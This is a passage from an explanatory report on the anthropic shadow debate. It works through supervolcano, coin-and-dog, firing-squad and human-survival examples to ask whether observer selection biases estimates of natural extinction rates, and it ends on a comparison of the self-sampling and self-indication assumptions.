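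Imagine twenty planets that face these odds for a million years. On ten of them the volcano stays quiet and everyone lives. On the other ten it erupts, and only one of those still has people at the end. Eleven planets are then inhabited, and one of the eleven has an eruption in its past. An inhabitant who knows the odds but has not yet looked at the rocks should therefore give a probability of 1/11 to an eruption in her own planet's past. In general, this probability is

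*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

The numerator is the chance that the catastrophe happened and people survived it. The denominator adds the chance that it never happened, giving the total chance that people are still there.

Ćirković and colleagues divide *P* by this result to get an "overconfidence parameter", which simplifies to (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*. In the example it is 0.55/0.1, or 5.5, and they conclude that the actual probability of the eruption is 5.5 times the initial estimate. Ćirković introduced the parameter in 2007, writing that inferences from the past become unreliable once it exceeds 1 and rather useless when it is much larger.

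The factor grows quickly as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. With *P* at 0.5, it is 1.5 if humanity has an even chance of surviving, 50.5 if the chance is one in a hundred, and 500.5 if it is one in a thousand. The factor has no upper limit because, as *Q* falls towards 0, the top of the fraction approaches 1 − *P* while the bottom approaches 0. Their objection to the argument from cosmic rays rests on this unlimited bias. The factor is also larger for rarer events. If *Q* is 0.1, it rises from 5.5 to 9.9 when *P* drops from 0.5 to 0.01.

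The arithmetic is correct, but it is not obvious how it bears on anyone's estimate. For someone who already knows *P*, 1/11 is the chance of an eruption in the *past*. She also knows that the chance for the next million years is still 1/2, so she underestimates nothing. A bias could arise only if someone who did not know *P* counted past eruptions and used their frequency as an estimate. Thomas finds the passage hard to decipher, and tentatively reads "initial estimate" as the observed frequency. On that reading, the claim is about inferring *P* from the record, but the formula starts with *P* and gives the chance of a past eruption.

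### The crater diagram

Ćirković and colleagues distinguish the true distribution of a hazard, which forecasters need, from the distribution of its traces. For impacts, the true distribution depends on the asteroids and comets that cross Earth's orbit, and the traces are craters and shocked glass. For supervolcanoes, it depends on hot spots under the crust, and the traces are collapsed craters, ash and layers in ice cores. Erosion destroys many traces of old events, and geologists try to allow for this. Ćirković and colleagues say that a further correction is needed for observation selection effects.

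"Anthropic Shadow: Observation Selection Effects and Human Extinction Risks" plots the missing events on a chart of severity against time. A diagonal line separates the disasters compatible with our existence from those that are not, which lie in the "anthropic shadow". The line slopes because life needs time to recover from a mass extinction, typically tens of millions of years. The impact at Chicxulub in Mexico, which probably killed the dinosaurs, happened about 65 million years ago and did not stop humans from evolving, but a similar impact two million years ago might well have done so. The more recent the period, the milder its worst disaster must have been.

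As a possible illustration, they plot known craters by size and age, using the 2010 edition of the Earth Impact Database. The plot shows almost no large, recent craters, and Chicxulub is the only clear outlier. They add that we could never find traces of an object 100 km wide that hit the Earth at any time in the past 545 million years. We should not infer from the absence of such traces that these impacts hardly ever happen.

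That last statement may be true, but the diagram is weak evidence of a shadow. Very large impacts are rare, so a short recent period will often contain none. Suppose that impacts the size of Chicxulub occur at random, on average once every 100 million years. Even without observer selection, the chance of none in the last 65 million years is then e^(−0.65), or about 52%. If selection made an empty corner in the diagram certain, the likelihood ratio in favour of a shadow would still be less than 2.

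Readers of the paper raised other doubts in *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, a discussion on LessWrong. One reader plotted the craters again and found even less sign of a shadow than in the original plot. There was now an impact in the supposedly empty corner of the plot, and medium-sized craters were, if anything, more common in recent times, though better records of recent impacts might explain that. The same reader worried that the original analysis relied on two data points. Another commenter thought the chance of a planet-killing impact is probably falling over time, in which case any downward trend in the craters could be real.

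### Which hazards the bias is supposed to affect

Ćirković and colleagues apply the argument only to a hazard that meets three conditions: it could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, its frequency is sufficiently uncertain, and estimates of that frequency come largely from evidence on Earth. They name four hazards that broadly meet these conditions: impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars or gamma-ray bursts, and extremely strong solar flares.

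The third condition matters most in practice, because evidence from elsewhere does not depend on our survival. Astronomers can estimate how often stars explode by watching other galaxies. The Moon should help with impacts, since its craters erode far more slowly than the Earth's. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody could date a large set of lunar craters precisely, and that most of the big ones date from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago. But they acknowledge that direct searches for asteroids are now more useful than craters for estimating the present danger, apart from a faint possibility that the searches have missed a population of large, dark objects.

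Supervolcanoes are the best remaining case. They happen on Earth, the evidence for them is on Earth, and one may have caused the extinction 251 million years ago that killed up to 96% of species other than bacteria. Most human-made dangers have too short a record to meet the third condition.

### The coin and the dog

Thomas rebuilds the model so that someone has to estimate *P*. In his Supervolcano case, each generation on Earth faces a chance *P* of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with chance *Q*. Jack belongs to the *n*th generation, where *n* is large, and he knows *Q* but not *P*. He learns from the rocks what fraction of earlier generations began with an eruption. Naturally, none of those eruptions was fatal. Thomas concludes that Jack should become confident that *P* is close to the fraction he found.

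He starts with a straightforward case. Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out how biased it is. If the chance of heads is *p*, any particular sequence with *k* heads in *n* tosses has probability *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*). This probability is largest when *p* equals *k*/*n*, and the peak gets narrower with more tosses. Jacob will therefore become confident that the chance of heads is close to the fraction of heads he saw, whatever open-minded prior he began with.

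Thomas then adds a dog, Gemma, who is usually calm but gets excited by portraits. Each time she sees heads, she barks with a known probability, 1 − *Q*. During Jacob's tosses she never barks. If the coin came up heads *k* times, the probability of her silence is *Q*^*k*, because she had to keep quiet *k* times. This expression does not include *p*, the chance of heads. A coin that favours heads makes barking more likely, but only by producing more heads, and Jacob has already counted those. Her silence therefore multiplies the likelihood of every value of *p* by the same number, so his estimate does not change.

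In Supervolcano, eruptions correspond to heads and a fatal eruption to a bark. If Jack's survival counts as evidence in the same way as Gemma's silence, then once he knows the number of eruptions, the fact that none was fatal gives him no further evidence about *P*.

Toby Crisford had made this argument earlier. In 2019 he described a biased coin that could cause someone to paint a blue tile red, and asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum why the observers in the 2010 paper should correct their estimates when someone looking at a still-blue tile should not. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, replaced the tile with a planet where catastrophes never kill anyone, but each has some chance of turning the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky after a million years will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies, but they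 can ignore the colour of the sky when they estimate the rate from their records. When Thomas's paper appeared, Crisford commented that this was exactly the claim he had been arguing for.

### How both statements can be true

Thomas accepts two statements that seem to conflict. If Jack knew *P*, he should expect to find fewer past eruptions than *P* implies. But if he knows how many eruptions there were, he should estimate *P* at the observed frequency, without raising it.

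A numerical example makes it easier to see why. Suppose that Gemma, the dog, barks at 90% of heads and that Jacob has either a fair coin or one that lands heads 1 time in 11. He tosses it eleven times, sees a single head, and hears no bark. The table shows the expected results of a million games with each coin.

| | Fair coin | Coin with a 1 in 11 chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Games played | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
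| Games with no bark | about 1,400 | about 391,000 |
| Games with no bark and exactly one head | about 540 | about 38,600 |
| Share of the silent games that have exactly one head | 39% | 10% |

A fair coin averages 5.5 heads in eleven tosses. In the few of these games where the dog stays silent, the average is one, because games with many heads nearly always include a bark. The factor of 5.5 in the 2010 paper is the ratio of these two averages, and it is correct *when the coin is fair*.

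But Jacob does not know which coin he has. About 39,100 games in the table match what he observed, one head and no bark, and nearly 99% of them used the coin that rarely lands heads. If the two coins were equally likely to begin with, he should be nearly 99% sure that he has that one. The dog does not change this figure, because without her both columns would have ten times as many matching games and the ratio between them would still be about 72 to 1.

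Thomas's objection is, in effect, that the 2010 paper uses only the bottom row. For someone who already knows that the dog was silent, learning that there was one head favours the fair coin by about 4 to 1. Thomas grants the equivalent point about volcanoes, and says that this evidence becomes stronger as the record gets longer. But the paper's argument leaves out the silence itself, which favours the other coin by about 280 to 1 and also becomes stronger evidence with a longer record. Dividing 280 by 4 gives roughly the 72 to 1 that Jacob would have got from the coin alone.

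Psychologists call this kind of error base-rate neglect. Thomas uses the usual example, a medical test. Suppose only 1% of people with a disease test negative, while everyone without it does. A negative result is strong evidence that a patient is healthy. But if her symptoms had made her doctor 99.9% sure she was ill, the doctor should still be about 91% sure after the negative test. Doctors have to combine a test result with what they already had good reason to believe. Similarly, Jack has good reason to think eruptions are rare before he looks at any rocks, because his ancestors lasted through *n* generations.

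Thomas makes the same criticism of a 2019 paper by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, who used the age of our species to set an upper limit on the natural rate of human extinction. By itself, a history of 200,000 years favours a rate of one in 100 million per year over a rate of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors worried that a species might need a long time to produce anyone able to study its past, so any such person would be bound to find that the species had already survived a long time. In one of their models, observers appear after a fixed time. If that time were the full 200,000 years, our survival to date would favour neither rate. Thomas answers that they took it as given that humans survived long enough to become observers, and failed to count that survival as evidence for a low extinction rate. When he counts it, he gets the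 original ratio.

### A check on the paper's formula for many events

Ćirković and colleagues also give a more general model, with *N* periods in which a disaster could strike. The chance of a disaster in each period is α, and the chance that a disaster is lethal is β. They write the probability that observers exist and find *k* disasters in their past as

(number of ways to choose *k* periods out of *N*) × α^*k* × (1 − α)^(*N*−*k*) × (1 − β)^*k*.

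This formula is enough for a check that neither they nor Thomas carries out. It separates into a part that contains α and a part that contains β, and the part with α is Jacob's formula for a coin. If one starts, as the paper does, by treating all values of α and β as equally likely, the most probable value of α after seeing the record is *k*/*N*, the observed frequency. Its average is (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Neither value would change if disasters never killed anyone, so on the paper's assumptions the estimated rate needs no correction for observer selection.

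Survival does change the estimate of lethality. The average value of β starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/(*k* + 2) after *k* disasters. In the paper's example of two disasters in four periods, the estimated rate is 1/2 and the estimated lethality drops to 1/4. Someone who has lived through several disasters has some reason to think that such disasters are less deadly than she feared. If there were none, the estimate stays at 1/2, as Ćirković and colleagues point out.

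They also sum the formula over all values of *k* to find the probability that observers exist at all, which simplifies to (1 − αβ)^*N*. Observers are therefore most likely to exist where disasters are rare or mild. They conclude that the survivors in a simulation of many worlds would be a strongly biased sample. That is correct, but the bias is towards safe worlds, and the factor of 5.5 leaves out this same base rate.

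The separation depends on a prior that treats frequency and lethality as unrelated. If frequent kinds of disaster tend to be mild, then surviving several of them is evidence of mildness and, indirectly, of a higher frequency. The separation also requires a complete record. Suppose that erosion has hidden half of all eruptions, that 10% of eruptions are survivable, and that geologists find one eruption in eleven periods. A geologist who doubles the count will estimate the rate at 2/11, or 18%. But an extra eruption would probably have killed everyone, so a past that produced geologists is unlikely to include a hidden one. Including survival in the calculation lowers the estimate to 9.6%, barely above the visible 1/11, whereas the shadow argument would have raised it.

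### What defenders of the shadow can still claim

Replies to Thomas so far have mostly been informal, and some writers still use the idea without defending it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the anthropic shadow, last edited in 2022, presents the underestimate as a fact. *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025) is an essay on world affairs built around the shadow, and one commenter compared this to believing that a God-given psychic power protects civilisation from extinction.

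The most careful defence came before Thomas's paper, in Jonas Moss's comments on Crisford's post. Moss distinguished a bird's-eye view, which covers every possible history, from a worm's-eye view, which covers only the histories in which the worm is alive. He argued that if worms cannot live under a green sky, a worm should calculate its probabilities from the blue-sky histories alone. On this reasoning, the factor of 5.5 holds in full. Among surviving histories, one eruption in eleven periods is equally probable whether eruptions are harmless and have a 1 in 11 chance per period or have a 1 in 2 chance and kill everyone 90% of the time, so the record cannot distinguish the two cases. Anyone who then learned from other evidence that eruptions do kill everyone 90% of the time would have to conclude that the true eruption rate was 1/2 per period.

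The drawback is that one's own existence can never count as evidence of anything. Crisford challenged Moss with a version of Russian roulette, and Moss came to think his method was incoherent because it assumed survival when estimating a risk but not when deciding whether to take it again. He concluded that this "strongly suggests" the bird's-eye view, but he remained uneasy about pretending that we could have observed our own non-existence. Thomas addresses that unease by comparing Jack with an observer on Mars, who would have lived to see a fatal eruption on Earth.

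Will Howard framed a similar objection as a choice between risks in the forum discussion of Thomas's paper. Each player watches someone draw balls from a jar, putting each one back, and dies if a red one comes out. After some number of rounds, those still alive may either risk another draw or accept a fixed 10% chance of death. Every survivor has seen only green balls. Howard argued that survivors who learn from this in the ordinary way will nearly always risk the draw, even when its chance of killing them is above 10%, so they make a predictable mistake. He later wrote a simulation and withdrew the objection.

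An example shows what he missed. Suppose that half the jars have 20% red balls and half have 5%. Before the first draw, the average risk is 12.5%, so a player should prefer the fixed 10%. After ten green balls, most players with a dangerous jar are dead, and about 85% of the survivors have a safe one. The survivors' average risk on the next draw is 7.3%, so they are right to draw again. Drawing is the wrong choice for those with dangerous jars, but no survivor can tell which jar she has, and more people would die overall if every survivor took the fixed 10% instead. So a person choosing a policy before the game would want her later self to treat the rounds she had survived as evidence about her jar. *Anthropically Blind*, a 2023 LessWrong post, makes a related complaint, that the anthropic shadow is "reflectively inconsistent".

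Crisford found that the anthropic shadow does arise if there are very many inhabited planets and an observer treats herself as a random draw only from observers at the same point in their planet's history. He thought this choice of reference class was arbitrary and hard to define outside a toy model. In the discussion of Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden found that Ćirković and colleagues never argue for such a choice or mention reference classes.

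Recent general work on anthropic reasoning bears on the base rate. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, treat the probability that a particular reasoner exists as part of the likelihood, and multiply it by the probability of being that reasoner among all observers. They allow people to take their own existence as given, as the self-sampling assumption does, provided their priors already account for it. On this view, if Jack takes his existence as given, his prior should already favour low eruption rates. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that the reasoning applies to any set of things subject to uncertain selection, not just observers. If so, examples with coins and dogs are a fair way to test it.

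Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, offers a different defence, based on fragility. He compares the world to a bomber returning from a raid full of holes. It can still fly, but many such planes crashed on landing. Similarly, a planet that survived by luck might be close to a tipping point that some new stress, such as rapid warming, would push it over. This is a reasonable warning about unprecedented events, and Thomas's argument does not refute it, because he assumes that the future resembles the past. But it does not imply that past eruptions or impacts were more frequent than the record indicates. It also requires independent evidence that the climate is near a tipping point, because survival alone does not show this.

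A clean record also leads to underestimates for an ordinary reason. If a possible event has never happened, its observed frequency is zero, but its chance is above zero. A commenter, Trammell, compared this to estimating the chance of rain during a drought, and Thomas makes the same point with a coin that lands tails a thousand times in a row. The remedy in both cases is to start from a sensible prior and lower the estimate as the clean record grows, with no special allowance for observers.

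The selection effect is still useful to someone with good evidence about *P* from another source. Suppose astronomers using telescopes found enough large asteroids to produce several times as many impacts as geologists could find craters for. If most of those impacts would have prevented our existence, we should expect to find fewer craters than the asteroid count implies, so the shortage need not mean that the astronomers were wrong. They could then forecast future impacts from the telescope data without correcting the crater count.

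## Whether it matters that we could not have observed our own extinction

The comparison with the barking dog works only if our survival counts as evidence in the same way as the dog's silence. Jacob could have heard a bark, but nobody on Earth could have found a fatal eruption in the planet's past. Defenders of the anthropic argument treat this difference as decisive, on the general principle that an observation is no evidence if the observer could not have observed anything else.

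### The firing squad

A story in John Leslie's book *Universes* (1989) seems to refute the principle. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. He naturally suspects that they missed on purpose. Yet he could not have observed his own death, so if the principle is right, being alive gives him no grounds for suspicion.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much evidence he would have to ignore. Suppose each marksman who is trying to kill him misses one time in ten, independently of the others. If all fifty are trying to kill him, the probability that they all miss is 10^−50, whereas he is sure to survive if they have agreed to spare him. Even if he had put the chance of such a plot at one in a million beforehand, the odds that there was a plot would be about 10^44 to 1 after he survived.

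Philosophers use the story in a dispute about cosmology. The constants of physics seem to lie in a narrow range that permits life, and according to the fine-tuning argument this is more likely if someone designed the universe than if the constants took their values by chance. The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that we could not have observed constants that rule out life. One can reject the fine-tuning argument for other reasons and still think that the prisoner is right to be suspicious. But Sober's objection has the same form as the argument about survival, so it matters here whether it works. Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, reconstructs the reasoning, which goes like this when applied to the prisoner:

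1. We should use all our evidence, including what we know about how we got it.
2. An angler who catches a large fish and knows that her net has a coarse mesh should therefore ask how likely that catch was *given the mesh*. It was certain whatever the pond holds, so she learns nothing about the pond.
3. The prisoner also knows something about how he got his evidence, namely that he is alive to observe the result.
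4. Given that he is alive to observe it, he is certain to find himself alive, whether the marksmen plotted or missed by luck.
5. So the likelihood ratio is 1, and his survival is no evidence of a plot.

Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, replies that this view commits Sober to rejecting obviously correct inferences in everyday cases, which Sober had accepted involve a selection effect. Weisberg thinks Sober was confused about which facts belong in the background when calculating a likelihood. As Kotzen describes the alternative, the background should include only conditional facts about what one could not have observed. The prisoner knows that if a bullet kills him, he will not observe it. That is true whether or not there is a plot, and it does not imply that he lives. With only this in the background, his survival is still certain if there is a plot and still has a probability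 of 10^−50 if there is not. Step 4 makes the much stronger assumption that he survived, which is what he has just learned.

Kotzen doubts that anyone can draw a principled line between background and evidence. If all the facts about the process of observation belong in the background, then so does the fact that the process produced a large fish. An angler with a *fine* net would then learn nothing from her catch either, because she was certain to catch a large fish given that she caught one. The same reasoning applies to any observation, so nothing would ever be evidence for anything.

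His solution is to treat facts about how we got the evidence as more evidence. Let *H* be a hypothesis, *I* the facts about how someone made the observation, and *E* what they found. Kotzen compares hypotheses by the probability they give to *I* and *E* together:

P(*I* and *E* | *H*) = P(*I* | *H*) × P(*E* | *H* and *I*).

Sober compares only the last factor. The two methods agree whenever *I* is equally probable on every hypothesis, as in Eddington's pond, where the size of the mesh does not depend on the fish. They disagree about the firing squad, where *I* is the fact that the prisoner is alive to look. A plot makes *I* 10^50 times as probable.

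When we apply the same formula to the argument about survival, the last factor is 1 for every rate of catastrophe. All the evidence about the rate is therefore in P(*I* | *H*), the probability that a planet lasts long enough to have observers. Sober's method ignores this probability.

Someone might answer that the prisoner is a special case because he was alive before the shots and could wonder whether he would survive them, whereas nobody can wonder beforehand whether they will come to exist. Kotzen therefore imagines a case about coming to exist. He knows that, just after fertilisation, doctors put the egg from which he grew into a petri dish and either stored it carefully or threw it around the laboratory. He thinks his existence today is evidence that they stored it carefully, even though he could never have observed the other outcome.

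Kotzen also points out that a bystander at the execution can treat the prisoner's survival as evidence of a plot, since the bystander could have seen the prisoner die. On Sober's method, the bystander and the prisoner would watch the same shots miss and draw different conclusions. Kotzen grants that a determined opponent could accept these results, but he counts them against the method.

### Choosing the sample

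Thomas changes one detail in each of the cases that make the principle attractive, to show that they do not support it. In his version of Eddington's pond, an angler has a net with six-inch holes that she knows was designed to catch every fish in the pond. The size of the holes then shows that there are no small fish. The net could not have caught a small fish in either version, so that impossibility cannot be what makes the original catch worthless as evidence.

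He adds that the original example works only if Sarah knows that the mesh is coarse. If the holes were just as big but she had no idea of their size, a catch of only large fish would be some evidence that the pond has no small ones, even though she still could not have caught a small fish.

Kotzen describes a research assistant who knows what is in the lake and picks a net to suit. To put numbers on a slightly modified version of his example, suppose the lake is equally likely to hold mostly large fish or mostly small ones, and the assistant brings the matching net nine times out of ten. If he brings a coarse net, the angler should be 90% sure, before she casts it, that most of the fish are large. Catching a large fish adds no further evidence, so she should still be 90% sure afterwards. One could say that the net is the evidence and the fish is not. Kotzen accepts this, because what matters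 is how confident she should be, not which fact justifies her confidence.

Thomas's other example concerns a diet. David seeks out ten people who eat a Mediterranean diet and have reached the age of 100. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, of course, but this is little or no evidence that the diet is good for the heart, because he could presumably have found ten such people even if it were quite unhealthy. In the second version, David picks ten people at random when they are young, and all of them happen to reach 100. This would be good evidence for the diet, even if their medical records were identical to those of the first group. If the diet doubled a person's chance of living to 100 from 1% to 2%, the result would be about a thousand times as probable as without that benefit.

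The deciding factor is whether David would have ended up with ten centenarians regardless. Thomas finds a comparison between survival and survivorship bias in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), and this comparison therefore needs a further premise about how Earth came to be the planet we study. Nobody searched the galaxy for a planet that still had people and handed us its records, nor did anyone pick Earth at random four billion years ago and wait to see what would happen. Thomas thinks neither version of the diet story exactly matches our position, and he constructs a closer comparison.

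### The observer on Mars

Thomas compares Jack, who is estimating how often supervolcanoes erupt, with Jill, who lives on Mars, where a parallel series of generations faces no risk of extinction. Jill learns all about the Earth, including how often eruptions occurred and that none was fatal. She would still be alive to find out if one had been fatal, so the principle gives her no reason to ignore the survival of the Earth's people. She can use the record to estimate the eruption rate just as she would use a series of coin tosses.

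Suppose Jack and Jill compare notes by radio until they agree on every fact about both planets. They both know how eruptions work, how deadly they are, and the history of the universe up to the present, including the number of eruptions. They also know that Jack lives on Earth and Jill on Mars, and each knows "I am either Jack or Jill". The only relevant difference left between their evidence is that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill".

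Knowing that he is Jack could justify a different estimate from Jill's only if "I am Jack" were more probable at some eruption rates than at others. But the evidence they share leaves just two possibilities at every rate, being Jack or being Jill, and the natural view is that these are equally likely. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so learning that he is Jack gives him no reason to change his estimate. Thomas acknowledges that some philosophers would let Jack divide the probability unequally. He argues elsewhere that they are wrong, and adds that even if they were right, this would not show a difference between Jack's position and Jill's.

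Thomas argues that Jack, like Jill, has to investigate to know that no eruption was fatal. Jack has to learn how eruptions work and that he lives on Earth. He could not tell from his existence alone that he was not Jill.

The comparison depends on Jill having only the Earth to study. If someone had searched thousands of planets and sent her the records of one because it still had people, she would be in the same position as David with his centenarians. A defender of the anthropic argument may say that Jack is like Jill in this second case, because he was bound to find himself on a planet with people. The defender must then assume that Jack could have found himself on any inhabited planet. That assumption may be right, but it does not follow from the fact that Jack could not have observed his own absence.

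### Two hundred thousand years of human survival

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) faced this question in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They used the age of our species to set an upper limit on the natural extinction rate, because a list of known hazards would omit the ones nobody has thought of. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant *μ*, the probability of surviving at least *t* years is e^(−*μt*). They looked for values of *μ* that would make our survival to date very improbable.

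Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long is one in ten if the extinction rate is 1 in 87,000 a year, and one in a million if it is 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate is likely to be below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Because the calculation gives only likelihoods, someone with a strong enough prior for a high rate could still doubt this conclusion. Older starting points give lower limits on the rate, provided that our ancestors faced the same rate as we do.

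| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly rate at which survival has a 1 in 10 chance | Yearly rate at which survival has a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Early fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | about 1 in 255,000 | about 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

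Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then asked whether an observation selection effect had made these limits too low. Such an effect would arise because a species needs time before it can date its own fossils and draw conclusions from them. They call this ability "observerhood" and note that it doesn't require consciousness, since a machine would have the same problem if the quantity it was estimating affected its ability to make the estimate. To correct for the effect, they calculated how probable our record is *given* that humans become observers before they die out.

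The size of the correction depends on how a species becomes an observer. In the first model, this takes a single chance event, such as a mutation that makes complex language possible, which is equally likely in any year. Even if that event usually takes billions of years, the correction is modest: the limit of 1 in 87,000 weakens to roughly 1 in 50,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. The reason is similar to Tegmark and Bostrom's point about the date of the Earth's formation. If species typically died out after 1,000 years, the few that became observers would have done so unusually early and would typically find a history of about 1,000 years, so a history of 200,000 years would still be surprising.

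The correction is larger in two other models, where the event grows more likely over time or requires several steps in sequence. With enough steps, the correction becomes severe because an early start is almost impossible. It is most extreme in the fourth model, where observerhood takes a fixed time. If that time is nearly 200,000 years, the corrected calculation can no longer exclude extinction rates above 1 in 10,000 a year.

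Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the fourth model is implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, they put humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years at 1 in 200 million, though e^(−20) is nearer to 1 in 500 million. Anyone who uses the model to defend such a high rate must accept that humanity survived against those odds, and that early humans were even less likely to develop science quickly. Archaeology also suggests that the timing of cultural and technological developments varied a good deal. Symbolic art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but there is evidence of them in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago.

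Thomas's objection that the correction assumes part of the evidence applies even to the fourth model. For the case where observerhood takes exactly 195,000 years to develop, the next table divides the record into the part the correction assumes and the part it counts as evidence.

| Yearly extinction rate | Chance of lasting the first 195,000 years | Chance of then lasting another 5,000 years | Chance of the whole record |
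|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.998 | almost 1 | 0.998 |
| 1 in 87,000 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| 6.9 in 100,000 (about 1 in 14,000) | 1.4 in a million | 0.71 | 1 in a million |

The corrected calculation uses only the third column, where the values are fairly high for all three rates. Almost all the evidence against high rates is in the second column. Multiplying the two columns gives the original probabilities, as we would expect from Kotzen's formula.

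The result also holds for the other models. We know that humans have already become observers, not just that they do so at some point before extinction. The probability of what we know is therefore the probability that humans have lasted 200,000 years, e^(−*μt*), multiplied by *F*, the probability that they have become observers by now, given that they lasted. Since *F* does not depend on the extinction rate *μ*, it cancels when we compare two rates, which leaves the estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues began with.

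The cancellation requires the speed at which humans became observers to be unrelated to the danger they faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make the same assumption for natural hazards, but it could be false. For example, if harsh climates both threatened early humans and pushed them to develop language, *F* would depend on the extinction rate. Jack and Jill would then both need to correct for this, so it would not show that Jack's evidence is worse than Jill's.

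Readers who reject this reasoning can use evidence that depends much less on humans having happened to survive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite fossil estimates for mammals of up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year for each species. Humans and their close extinct relatives typically lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for its gaps. Both figures are consistent with the limits inferred from our own survival. There have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, an average of one every 30 million years.

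Ćirković and colleagues used the Toba eruption as their model of a narrow escape. Sediment from an East African lake shows no sign of a volcanic winter at the time, and people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Most great apes show no sharp fall in numbers around that date. A short, severe winter followed by a quick recovery might not show up in the climate record, which averages over decades. Even so, this evidence makes it less likely that humanity survived Toba only by extraordinary luck.

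Snyder-Beattie and colleagues emphasise that the 200,000-year record of human survival, like the date of the Earth's formation, sets no limit on the risk from human inventions. They give a rough comparison with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in 1962 would have been more than four times their most cautious limit on the yearly risk from all natural causes combined.

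### Whether one's own existence is ordinary evidence

Both Kotzen and Thomas hold that a person might not have existed, so the fact that they do exist supports some hypotheses over others. A defender of the anthropic argument may reject this. The prisoner can revise the opinion he had about the marksmen before they fired, but Jack had no opinion about volcanoes before he existed, so he never discovered that he existed and had no earlier view to revise.

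This is an instance of the problem of old evidence, the puzzle of how a fact can support a hypothesis if one was already certain of the fact. Kotzen handles it with objective chances. Suppose everyone knows Mary has won a lottery three times in a row, and someone only now asks whether the lottery was fair. Her wins are evidence that someone rigged it, no matter how long people have known about them, because a fair lottery was very unlikely to produce them. On this approach, a high rate of fatal eruptions makes it unlikely that the Earth will still have people after many generations, whether or not anyone was ever unsure of the outcome. Kotzen notes that some philosophers think the problem is harder than this.

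A defender can also take existence as given from the start, but Brewer and colleagues hold that the prior must then account for it. To conclude that survival is no evidence at all, the defender has to leave existence out of both the prior and the likelihood. Jill has no reason to do the same, so she and Jack could agree on the whole history of both planets, start with the same opinions about volcanoes, and still disagree about the chance of an eruption in the next generation.

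Another reply accepts that Jack and Jill should agree, but disputes what their estimate should be. Fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live, and so the number of people Jill might have turned out to be. Thomas points out that it therefore matters when Jill matches her probabilities to the known chances. If she does so before she knows who she is, learning that she is Jill will raise her probability for histories with fewer people, and her probabilities will generally stop matching the chances. If she waits until she knows who she is, the ordinary analysis of the coin applies. Thomas prefers the second option, but expects others to disagree. Someone who chooses the first may find survival less reassuring than he does, but for a reason that applies equally to Jill, who could have watched life on Earth end.

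## When assumptions about observers change the answer

The disagreement about when Jill should match her probabilities to the chances is part of a wider one about how to reason when you might be any of several observers. Most of the literature uses one of two rules. The first is the self-sampling assumption (SSA). As *Is Many Likelier than Few?* words it, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the set you count yourself as drawn from. The rule does not specify this class, which could contain every intelligent being, only humans, or only people who know how to date a volcanic eruption.

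*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) describes a procedure in which you first give each possible world the probability it would have if you ignored observers. Then, within each world, you treat yourself as equally likely to be any member of the reference class who actually exists there.

Under the second rule, the self-indication assumption (SIA), your own existence is evidence for worlds with more observers. You multiply the probability of each world by the number of observers in it before you consider which of them you might be.

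Thomas illustrates the difference with Jacob, who thinks it equally likely that the world contains 10 people or 100. He exists either way, but he does not yet know which person he is. Under SSA, the probability of being Jacob is 1/10 in the small world and 1/100 in the large one, so learning his name makes the small world 10 times as likely as the large one. Under SIA, he starts out thinking the large world is 10 times as likely, and learning his name brings him back to even odds. If we replace Jacob's name with a place in the order of human births, the SSA calculation becomes the doomsday argument. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) describes SIA as the most common way to attack that argument.

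### One danger, several answers

An example invented for this report shows what the two rules imply about survival. Every planet of a certain kind faces a single danger, and a planet that doesn't survive it has no observers afterwards. Each planet survives with probability 0.9 on the safe hypothesis and 0.1 on the dangerous hypothesis. The two hypotheses start out equally probable, and we find that our planet has survived. In the table, "many planets" means enough for some to survive on either hypothesis.

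| Assumptions | Credence in "safe" |
|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | 0.90 |
| SIA | 0.90 |
| SSA, many planets, observers only after the danger | 0.50 |
| SSA, many planets, equal numbers of observers before and after | 0.84 |
| SSA, one planet, equal numbers of observers before and after | 0.90 |
| SSA, one planet, observers only after the danger, existence taken as given | 0.50 |

Ordinary updating compares the probability that our planet would survive under each hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, which turns even odds into 9 to 1.

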